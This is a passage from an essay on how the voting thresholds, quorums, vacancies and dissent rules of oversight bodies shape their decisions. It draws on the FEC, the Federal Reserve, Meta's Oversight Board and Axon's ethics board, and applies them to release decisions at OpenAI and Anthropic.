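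### Remedies for a lost quorum

Delegating to a smaller group lets work continue if the board arranges it in advance and states what happens when someone leaves the group. A safety board could delegate only the power to halt. Two members might then suspend a release until the full board can meet, but they could not approve one.

Holdover terms, which let members stay until their successors arrive, prevent vacancies only if members choose to stay. FEC commissioners may do so, and one of the two remaining has served past the end of her term since 2023. But Allen Dickerson left the day his term expired, and the commission lost its quorum (IVN, *FEC's Final Action Before Its Latest Shutdown*, 2025). The day before, he and three colleagues had voted 4–0 to fine a member of Congress. Holdover members can also be easy to pressure, because whoever makes the appointments can replace them at any time.

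A deadline for filling seats would address the cause of a lapsed quorum more directly. The president has no duty to nominate Federal Election Commission (FEC) commissioners on schedule. Trump named two candidates in February 2026, ten months after the FEC's quorum lapsed, and the Senate left their nominations pending for most of the year. An AI company would have a reason to meet such a deadline if missing it suspended releases.

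Under Delaware company law, the remaining directors can fill vacancies themselves, even if there are too few of them for a quorum, unless the company's documents provide otherwise. The sole director who awarded himself shares could have appointed a colleague first. The board can also name alternates for a committee, and the bylaws can let the committee members who attend unanimously choose another director to replace someone who is absent or disqualified. Similar rules would let a safety board fill seats quickly without depending on the company's goodwill, although a faction that held the last few seats could fill the rest with its allies. Outside organisations could agree in advance on a list from which the remaining members must choose.

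When seats fall vacant on a board that approves releases, lowering the quorum is the riskiest remedy. If the quorum were a majority of serving members, a company that had let four of seven seats go vacant would need only two people to meet and agree. A board that halts releases has more to gain from a shrinking quorum, because vacancies could otherwise leave it with too few members to act. The safest rule would let the quorum shrink for votes to halt a release but keep it fixed for votes to approve one.

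### Published transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The best evidence on what happens when a committee's discussions become public comes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which has twelve votes when all its seats are full. Its staff had recorded meetings for years to help write the minutes, and most members did not realise the transcripts still existed. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew outsiders would read the transcripts.

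In a 2005 study of Federal Open Market Committee transcripts from Alan Greenspan's years as chair, Ellen Meade found that members voiced disagreement with his interest-rate proposal about 30 percent of the time but formally dissented only about 8 percent of the time. The Israeli minutes show a similar pattern, though the committee's members were much more willing to vote no.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and David Stasavage then compared the periods before and after 1993 and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan once they knew about the transcripts. The committee already published its votes, so the change came from making the discussion public. This finding agrees with Fehrler and Hughes's experiment, in which transparency made committees worse at sharing what they knew.

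Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found a benefit as well in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software to sort members' statements by topic and compared newer members with experienced ones, assuming that newcomers have more to prove. At meetings, members first presented their views of the economy, often from prepared notes, and then debated interest rates. After 1993, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures in the first part, which suggests that they prepared better. In the second part, they raised fewer topics and stayed closer to what Greenspan talked about.

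To see which effect mattered more, the three economists measured how much a member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues discussed later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, so the better preparation seems to have outweighed the conformity. This measure is indirect, because a member can change the subject without improving the decision. The evidence also comes from a single committee with an unusually dominant chair, and other things changed in the same years.

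A safety board could publish the assessments that members write before they meet, with anything hazardous removed, and keep the debate private. This might encourage members to prepare without pushing them to conform.

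## Records of Meta's Oversight Board and Axon's ethics board

Two outside boards at technology companies have left public records of how their members disagreed. Meta's Oversight Board rules on individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta has promised to carry out its rulings. Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an ethics board that could only advise. But Axon asked its board whether to go ahead with a new product, which is much closer to deciding whether to release an AI model.

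### How the Oversight Board votes

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) allows between 11 and 40 members and assigns each case to a panel, which tries to reach consensus and decides by majority if it can't. The board's bylaws (2025) put five members on a standard panel, including at least one from the region the post mainly affects. All five must take part and none may abstain, so three votes make a majority and a yes-or-no question cannot end in a tie.

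Requiring full attendance would normally let one member block a decision by staying away. The bylaws prevent this by making the panel reschedule the meeting or replace the absent member. Under the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), the co-chairs choose the replacement. A safety board could copy this rule but draw the replacement by lot, because whoever chooses a substitute on a panel split 3–2 might be able to determine the result.

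The table applies the Board's main rules to a board of 21.

| Decision | Rule | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding a case | Majority of a five-member panel | 3 |
| Sending a case to a new panel | Majority of the entire board | 11 |
| Other board business | Majority of those present, with a quorum of 11 | 6 to 11 |
| Removing a member | Two-thirds of the other members | 14 |
| Changing the bylaws on the board's own procedures | Two-thirds of all members | 14 |

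Before a standard decision becomes final, every member of the Oversight Board can read and comment on the draft. Under the Board's charter, a new panel takes over if a majority of the entire Board asks for one. Otherwise the draft stands, so three members can decide for the whole Board.

The bylaws are less clear about how many objections that takes. They also refer to a majority vote, but define a majority by the number of members present, which could mean as few as six votes on a board of 21. The charter takes precedence, so the threshold should be 11. A safety board with a similar mismatch between two documents might not discover it until a launch depended on which threshold applied.

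Staff assign members to standard panels at random, as far as availability allows. This makes it harder for outsiders to know whom to lobby, but the result can depend on which members are drawn. Suppose 8 of 21 members share a view that the other 13 reject. Ignoring the regional requirement, the eight would have a majority on about 26 percent of panels. The other 13 have enough votes to send such a case to a new panel, except in urgent cases, which the bylaws let the panel decide without a vote of the full Board. A safety board that used small panels to save time would lose the same protection when a company was pressing for a quick answer.

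When the Oversight Board votes on business other than cases, members may abstain but may not vote by proxy. An abstention has the effect of a vote against. The Board must give eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting but only two days' notice of a remote one, or less in an imminent emergency. It can act without meeting if all members entitled to vote have advance notice. Unlike Delaware company law, the bylaws do not require everyone to consent. They also leave unclear how many votes such an action needs, since nobody is "present" when there is no meeting.

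### Removing members and changing the rules

The Oversight Board can request a member's removal only for breaking its code of conduct, and the request needs the support of two-thirds of the other members. This resembles the special majority and special reason that Schuett and colleagues recommend. But the Board's bylaws also let the individual managers of the company that runs the Board remove a member without this two-thirds vote, if the individual trustees of the trust that funds it consent. The managers and the trustees are the same three to six people, and Meta selects them. They too need a breach of the code, and they may not remove anyone for a decision about content.

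Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total. Their terms renew automatically if they want to continue and have fulfilled their contracts. This should reduce the pressure that seems to have kept first-term directors in China from dissenting.

Meta can rewrite the part of the bylaws that sets out its own obligations, but it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Board's members to take away an authority it has already granted the Board. The Board needs Meta's consent to change how it reviews cases. A safety board could use the same two-thirds rule to protect itself against a company that tried to narrow its role.

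### Minority views in the decisions

Under the Oversight Board's charter, a panel's decision "may" include the reasons for disagreement. The newer bylaws require the decision to include any concurring or dissenting views if the panel cannot agree, so a dissent reaches Meta and the public together with the ruling. Members may speak about a decision only through joint statements that cover all the views. The Board does not name the panel's members, which protects those who rule on violent or political posts. The European medicines committee, by contrast, names its dissenters.

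The panelist who leads the discussion drafts the decision or chooses a colleague to do it, so a member of the majority may end up describing the minority's reasons. Under the Oversight Board's rulebook, all five panelists must approve the text, which gives dissenters some control, but the rulebook does not specify what happens if one of them refuses. On a safety board, a member who lost the vote could use such a rule to delay a launch. Letting dissenters write their own section would avoid this problem.

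The Board also advises Meta on its policies, but minority views have weaker protection in that process. The lead drafter only has to "aim" to reflect significant minority views. The panel and then the full Board must approve the advice by a simple majority.

Published dissents have no formal weight under the charter, but they could influence later cases. The charter treats earlier decisions as highly persuasive when the facts are similar, and a new panel that wanted to depart from one could use the dissent's argument.

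### Caseload and timing

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). Of these, 32 were standard decisions, two were expedited, and 31 were summary decisions, in which Meta had already admitted its mistake and reversed itself. The report's highlights do not show how many decisions included a minority view or how long the cases took.

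Because the Board decides so few cases, the choice of cases may matter more than the number of votes needed to decide them. A committee of the Board chooses the cases by majority vote, and a majority of the full Board can overrule it. But Meta's lawyers first review the shortlist and can exclude cases the Board is not allowed to hear, such as those where a ruling could expose Meta to criminal liability. Meta can also decline to provide information if, for example, it considers the information unnecessary for the decision.

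The Oversight Board's bylaws allow up to 90 days to select a case and set a target of deciding it within 90 days of announcing the selection. A standard case can therefore take about six months and still meet both timelines. The 2024 rulebook set a stricter written limit, because its 90 days began when the Board received the appeal. Expedited cases have a 30-day limit, which would still be slow for an AI company that hands over its test results a week before a launch.

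The Board changed somewhat in 2025 and 2026. Its co-chairs joined the managers who approve its budget, but they got no vote on removing members. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes the Board's first review of how Meta disables whole accounts. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes a 2026 ruling on an account Meta banned for targeting public figures. Meta also agreed to pay $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Its previous contribution covered the years to 2027, so the Board still depends on Meta renewing its funding every few years.

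### Reviewing a post and approving a model

The Oversight Board mostly reviews decisions that Meta has already made. While a panel deliberates, the post stays up or down as Meta chooses. If the panel overrules Meta, the company has seven days to restore or remove the post. Some harm may already have happened, but a mistake about one post is usually limited and partly reversible. A simple majority of five people is easier to accept for such decisions than for a decision to release a model whose files anyone could then copy.

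The Oversight Board's rulings on posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law, but its broader recommendations do not. The Board counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and reports that 74 percent are complete, in progress or things Meta says it already does. Including the last group makes it hard to tell how much the Board changed.

In the second half of 2025, the Board took on a question that looks more like a release decision, when Meta asked what it should consider before expanding Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to posts, to other countries. The Board could give its view before the launch, but Meta did not have to follow it. The Oversight Board's votes are therefore binding only on single posts and accounts, and its votes on new products are advisory, like all the votes of Axon's ethics board.

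### Axon's vote on Taser drones

Axon set up its ethics board in 2018 to advise on police technology that uses AI. The company promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, but the operating principles in the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) included no voting rule. The board had eleven members at the time and often reached consensus. All eleven agreed to the report, which advised against facial recognition on body cameras. Axon followed the advice, but this required little change because the company had told the board that none of its staff were building face matching into a product.

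The next big question, which divided the board, was Axon's 2021 proposal for a Taser that police could mount on a drone and fire remotely. According to *Axon’s Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), the board spent more than a year on the proposal and considered only a limited pilot, in which police would use the drone where an officer might otherwise have to shoot somebody. Members first worked out the safeguards they would want, such as a lock that kept the weapon from firing until a supervisor approved. They then voted on whether the pilot should go ahead if Axon adopted all of them.

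This order made the vote more informative, because a member who voted no could not just be asking for better safeguards when the motion already included them. A safety board could likewise settle the conditions for a release first, then vote on the release with those conditions attached.

In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot, a decision every member found difficult. The four members in favour thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given that American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people over the previous year. The eight against thought that police departments often failed to enforce their own rules, and that Axon could not control which officers would end up with the weapon.

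Sources disagree about the size of the board. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives 13 members. A report by the members who later resigned gives 12, as does a press release from the Policing Project (2023), the New York University centre that provided the board's staff. Twelve is also the number of votes cast. The difference would have mattered if the board had needed two-thirds of all members to advise against a product, because eight votes are two-thirds of 12 but less than two-thirds of 13.

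### The announcement and the resignations

On June 2, 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much wider plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places, with surveillance cameras to help operators find an attacker. A gunman had just killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never evaluated this use. Axon told members about the plan shortly before announcing it, and they urged the company to wait. Smith argued that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

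Nine members resigned on June 6. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known their role was advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They objected this time because Axon had broken its promise to consult them and had proposed the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so if the board had 12 members, at least one of the nine who resigned had supported a careful trial.

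The vote was advisory and did not stop the announcement. But once members published the result, outsiders could see that the company had gone ahead with a broader version of what its advisers had just rejected.

The resignations seem to have had more effect. Friedman and colleagues report that Axon paused the project in response to them. But Axon backed down on Sunday and the resignation letter became public on Monday, according to WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*. Axon may have known by Sunday that members were leaving. It was also facing public criticism, some of it encouraged by EFF, a digital rights group that urged people to question Smith in an online discussion. The resignations were probably one of several causes of the pause.

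Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. In April 2023 the company still described drones with "less-lethal" weapons as an opportunity, and in July it bought a Belgian company that makes drones for military and police use, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon said it had not shipped any Taser drones.

The members published their reasons in January 2023, eight months after the vote. They had signed agreements not to disclose unreleased products, but they could discuss the drones because Axon had already announced them publicly. Their report gives the arguments on both sides and lists the safeguards, which a legislature or another company could use. It came too late to influence the June announcement and does not seem to have changed Axon's plans.

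### Resignation as a form of dissent

Unlike issuing a minority report, resigning doesn't require permission under the charter. It also attracts attention. But a member can resign only once, and then loses access to the company's plans. Axon's board disbanded after the nine left. An Axon executive vice-president heads its replacement, which advises on a limited number of products each year. In 2023, The Markup found no public reports from the new council, and Axon had apparently removed the old board's reports from its website.

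Resignations can also leave a company with a friendlier board. If all eight opponents of the pilot were among the nine who left, the three who stayed had all voted for it. If a board can only halt releases, resignations could leave it without a quorum and therefore unable to stop one. Its members should therefore vote to halt before they resign, and the charter should keep the halt in force until a new board reviews it.

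Axon's advisers had relatively little to lose by resigning. In 2019 the company offered each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, and some declined the money. An employee on an internal safety board risks a salary and perhaps a career by resigning, so a lack of resignations from such a board would be weak evidence that its members were satisfied.

Neither board's record settles how many votes a decision should need. Axon's board could not bind the company, so a different threshold would not have prevented the announcement. The Oversight Board has decided many more cases, but its rules do not require panels to publish their vote counts, so a reader who sees a minority view may not know whether the panel split 4–1 or 3–2. If panels had needed four votes, only the 3–2 decisions would have failed. The Board could let readers identify those decisions by publishing the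 vote count with each dissent, without naming members.

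## Voting rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body with real power over the company's managers, which Axon's advisers lacked. Outsiders know much more about who sits on these bodies than about their voting rules. Where a company's own rule is unknown, Delaware's default rules are a starting point, because both companies are Delaware corporations.

### The vote to remove Sam Altman

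On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, and the four also removed Brockman as chair.

Four of six votes is an absolute majority and exactly two-thirds, so it is enough under Delaware's default rule and most stricter ones. It would not have been enough under a charter that required five votes, or one that said "67 percent" instead of "two-thirds". But a five-vote rule would have let Altman and Brockman together block Altman's removal. A board that wants a supermajority for dismissing an executive can avoid this by excluding that executive from the count, which would have given the four directors 80 percent of the five remaining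 votes.

Altman returned four days after his removal, following what Stokel-Walker describes as an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. By then the board consisted only of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, so the other three could still have outvoted Sutskever 3–1. They gave way without losing a vote, and all four directors except D'Angelo left the board.

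A different voting threshold would not have helped OpenAI's directors make Sam Altman's dismissal last. They had the authority to dismiss him, but they needed employees who would work for his successor and investors who would keep funding the company. Their brief public explanation, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, gave staff little to weigh against their loyalty to him. A fuller statement of reasons might have persuaded some employees.

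An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI's directors could stop a release. Employees can accept a delayed model more easily than a new leader, since they can keep working on the model and the company can release it later. Investors might object just as strongly, though, if a lot of revenue depended on the launch.

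### OpenAI's release procedure

A release decision at OpenAI can pass through three stages, ending with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

| Who acts | Power over a release | What happens if members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | The chief executive decides anyway |
| Chief executive or stand-in | Releases the model or holds it back | One person decides, so there is no split |
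| Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt the release | A tie cannot pass a motion to halt |

The advisory group only makes recommendations, so a dissent within it could matter more than the vote count, provided the chief executive and the committee receive the dissent and the reasons for it.

Either the chief executive or the committee can hold back a model. The October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general describes the committee's power both as an approval right and as the authority to halt. To see how much the difference matters, suppose that the chief executive and each of four committee members independently judge a model correctly 70 percent of the time, and that a committee motion needs three votes to pass.

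| Who decides | False approval | False block |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive alone | 30% | 30% |
| Chief executive, and the committee can halt | 10% | 36% |
| Chief executive, and the committee must approve | 2.5% | 54% |

A committee that can halt a release prevents about two-thirds of the chief executive's false approvals and adds few false blocks. If the committee must approve releases, the company releases a quarter as many dangerous models but holds back more than half of the safe ones. The actual benefit is probably smaller under either reading, because the chief executive and the committee may rely on the same internal tests and so make the same mistakes.

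The committee had four members in late 2025. Unless the foundation has set a different rule, Delaware's default rules let three members hold a meeting and two of those three decide. When everyone attends, a halt needs three votes, but if one opponent is absent, two are enough. A single opponent is therefore better off attending. Two opponents can stop the halt either by voting against it, which produces a tie, or by staying away, which leaves the committee without a quorum.

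A fifth member would prevent ties when all members attend. The foundation's board has at least one other director with a relevant background, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The quorum under Delaware's default rule would remain three, the smallest majority of either four or five. Two members could therefore halt a release if only three attended, but a full meeting would require three votes.

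The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, so it could in principle replace directors who defied the committee. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in those circumstances it is hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer, so neither has to vote on a launch both as a director of the business and as a check on it.

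The committee's power could also change without a vote by its members, because it rests partly on OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general. One observer quoted by Fortune (2026) said it would not surprise him if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation. A clause requiring the committee's consent to any such change would give its members a say, but the attorneys general would have to agree to include it.

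### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI presented this as the company's decision. Under its usual procedure, Altman or his stand-in would have made the decision, perhaps on the advisory group's recommendation. The committee could also have asked for a delay. Kolter testified that it had done so twice with earlier models.

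If Altman held the model back on his own, the decision shows that the chief executive was willing to delay a launch, but not that anybody could have made him do so. If the committee required the delay over his objection, it would be the first clear example of the power to halt a launch being used against management. A statement in the company's name is consistent with either account. In future cases, OpenAI could announce which body made the decision and by what vote, without revealing anything hazardous.

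### The dismissed researchers' letter

In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, safety and alignment researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that employees used to be able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to do so. They ask OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

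The letter gives one side of a dispute. The three deny leaking information to the press and say they stayed within the company's norms, some of which were changing while they worked on an unprecedented investigation. They do not ask for a different threshold or minority reports.

Their requests still affect how well informed the committee's votes are, because its members do not test models themselves and depend on employees to tell them what went wrong. If a researcher keeps quiet about a worrying result, the committee may vote 4–0 for a release that all four members would have opposed had they known about it.

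Korbak and colleagues also want OpenAI to keep its promise of employee-like access for independent evaluators, which could give the committee a second source of evidence. The evaluators would help most if they could report to the committee without going through the managers whose launch they are assessing.

### A vacancy on Anthropic's board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the directors, and shareholders elect the other three. On paper, the directors chosen by the trust can outvote the others 4–3.

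In early October 2026, the directors elected by Anthropic's trust could not outvote the others, because one of their seats was empty. Jay Kreps had resigned in May, and loops found that the trust had not yet replaced him. The remaining trust-elected directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister, Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors. The company's certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

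The table shows what this vacancy does if each group votes together and everyone attends.

| Motion | All seats filled | One trust-elected seat vacant |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trust-elected directors support it | Passes 4–3 | Ties 3–3, and the chief executive can defeat it |
| Only the other directors support it | Fails 3–4 | Ties 3–3, and the chief executive can pass it |

With six directors, a 3–3 vote would fail under an ordinary majority rule, so the vacancy alone would stop the three trust-elected directors from passing a motion on their own but would still let them block one. The tie-break removes their power to block as well. In a vote on whether to release a model, for example, the three could neither halt the release nor withhold the board's approval, even if they were unanimous.

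The same thing can happen on a full board if one trust-elected director is ill, abstains or has to step aside. But if Amodei had a conflict and did not vote, the three trust-elected directors would win 3–2.

If Anthropic uses Delaware's default quorum, four trust-elected directors can meet and decide without the others, but three cannot. With one seat empty, three trust-elected directors could stay away to prevent a vote they expect to lose. Their absence would block a motion that needs the board's approval, but not a release that managers can make on their own. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that managers ask the board before a release.

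All of this assumes that directors vote with whoever elected them. They may not, so the 4–3 split gives the trust a chance at a majority but doesn't guarantee one. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are experienced executives who could disagree with one another about a model, and a founder worried about safety could side with any of them.

Anthropic seems not to have announced a replacement for Kreps before its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. In October it announced a new trustee, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). His appointment added a voter to the body that elects directors but did not fill the empty board seat. The trustees can restore the 4–3 majority at any time by electing a director, so a long vacancy on this board would result from their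 own delay.

The tie-break in the October certificate may also have changed, because loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the offering. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, describes the third shareholder-elected director as still to be named. If that seat and the trust's were both empty, the trust-elected directors would win any vote between the two groups 3–2, without a tie-break.

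### A safety committee of two

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In late October it had two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both hold seats filled by the trust rather than by the founders or other shareholders.

If the committee follows Delaware's defaults, its quorum is two and a motion needs both votes. Majority rule then requires unanimity, so each member has a veto. By objecting or missing the meeting, either member of such a committee could block a model's release if the committee had to approve it, or let the release go ahead if the committee could only halt it.

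A third member would remove this effect, because two of the three could still meet and decide when one was absent. If the committee's only power is to halt, the extra seat would also make the committee harder for a company to influence, because the company would have to win over two members instead of one.

### How the trustees vote

Anthropic's trust influences releases mainly through the directors it elects. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the company, describes five financially disinterested trustees who would appoint a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

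The trust's governing agreement was not public in early October, according to loops. Because the trust is small, the number of trustees who must agree matters. If a majority is enough, three trustees can choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. A high threshold for electing directors would weaken the trust whenever its members disagreed. Under a four-fifths rule, for example, two trustees could block an appointment and keep a seat empty, which on this board could give the chief executive control of a close vote.

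When trustees re-elect one another every year by majority vote, three trustees could decline to renew the other two and choose replacements who share their views. Short renewable terms might also discourage dissent, as they seem to have done among Chinese directors in their first term. A trustee's renewal depends on fellow trustees rather than on the company's managers, so the pressure would be to agree with the rest of the trust.

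The trust appeared to be a party to a second private document, a Voting Agreement, which loops points out might bind it to appoint directors in certain ways. If so, the trustees' vote could be a formality for some seats, no matter how many of them had to agree.

Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. loops supposes that this gives the trust time to act through its directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and says the trust can stop company decisions. However, the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

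The two accounts are compatible if the trust stops decisions by changing the board. Suppose the trustees learn of a planned transfer and three of their four directors oppose it. The trustees could vote to replace the fourth, and the new majority could then vote to stop the transfer. Both votes have to happen before the company acts, so the length of the notice period may matter as much as either threshold.

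### The founders' joint vote

Anthropic's seven co-founders have the most say over the three board seats that the trust does not control. They are the initial members of the Founder LLC, a company that holds a single Class F share. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of those three directors, but no right to profits.

The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1 percent share, so four of the seven control all of it. The three who are outvoted cannot use their part to support the other side. If three trustees are enough to act for the trust, four founders and three trustees could together fill every seat on the board.

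The number of founders needed falls as founders leave. Popular AI describes the rule as a majority of the continuing founders, which means three of five, or two of three. With three left, two people would control more votes than all the other shareholders together. Ya Libnan reports that the share starts to lose its special power once two or fewer founders or their successors are left, and that a founder can lose membership by quitting, selling too many shares or being removed for cause.

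If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A shares, the ordinary shares that the public can buy. For example, if six founders remain and split 3–3 between two candidates for director, the candidate who receives 60 percent of the Class A votes wins. A deadlock among the founders therefore lets the investors decide, which the structure otherwise prevents.

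This avoids a stalemate, but it can also give three founders a reason to cause one if they expect investors to agree with them. On a shareholder proposal to speed up releases, for example, the founders in favour would only need to prevent a majority against it and wait for the investors' votes, while the founders opposed would have to persuade a fourth colleague.

The prospectus also provides for a board without the founders' share, whose directors would be divided into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, KSL reports. If seven seats were split into groups of three, two and two, replacing a majority would require winning two annual elections. This would slow a takeover of the board, but it would protect directors less against a shareholder who, like the trust, could remove them between elections.

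### Overriding the trust

Anthropic's original design let a supermajority of shareholders amend the Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required supermajority would grow over time, to reflect the need for stronger commitment as the technology became more powerful. The trustees could also amend the trust with the shareholders' agreement or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors' agreement.

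The override was not in the certificate of incorporation that loops examined in October 2026. The certificate allowed the trust's special shares to become ordinary ones, but only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shares. If shareholders could act against the trustees' wishes, that power had to come from the trust agreement.

If an override counts all general votes together, and the founders hold 50.1 percent, other shareholders could not reach even a simple majority without them. The founders would need only some of the remaining votes. The table shows how many they would need at some possible thresholds, which are illustrations rather than Anthropic's own figures.

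| Share of all votes needed to override | Share of the other shareholders' votes the founders would need |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% |

By this count, raising the threshold from two-thirds to 85 percent roughly doubles the outside support the founders need. They can still veto any override at every threshold in the table.

Anthropic planned to issue employees other than the co-founders a Class E share that votes only on certain limited matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If doing so required separate approval by each class of shares, each group would have a veto, and the employees would be the trustees' main protection in a dispute with the founders. That protection would depend on whether employees could vote against their own executives without fear,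 a concern similar to the one the dismissed researchers raised at OpenAI.

### Defenders and critics of Anthropic's structure

Defenders and critics largely agree that others can overrule Anthropic's trust, but disagree about whether they should be able to. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes the shareholder supermajority as a failsafe against the trustees' actions, and the trust as a modest experiment. According to an academic paper discussed by Fortune, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can end the trust. On this view, a few trustees who chose one another should not permanently control a company that other people have invested in.

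The power to override the trustees is a weakness for someone who wants the trust to stop a dangerous release. The trustees are most likely to need their authority when a release is valuable and the founders and investors want it, which is also when an override would be easiest to pass. A higher override threshold helps only if the people whose votes are still needed would side with the trustees.

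Opinions also differ on the trustees. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and the trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Trustees with established reputations may find it easier to oppose the company. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier called relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

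Mowshowitz's criticism is about expertise, which no voting rule can provide. Trustees who cannot judge a model can elect directors who can, and can insist that those directors hear from outside evaluators. They would have to do so well before a launch, because if they wait until a disagreement has started, the model may be released before they can elect a new director.
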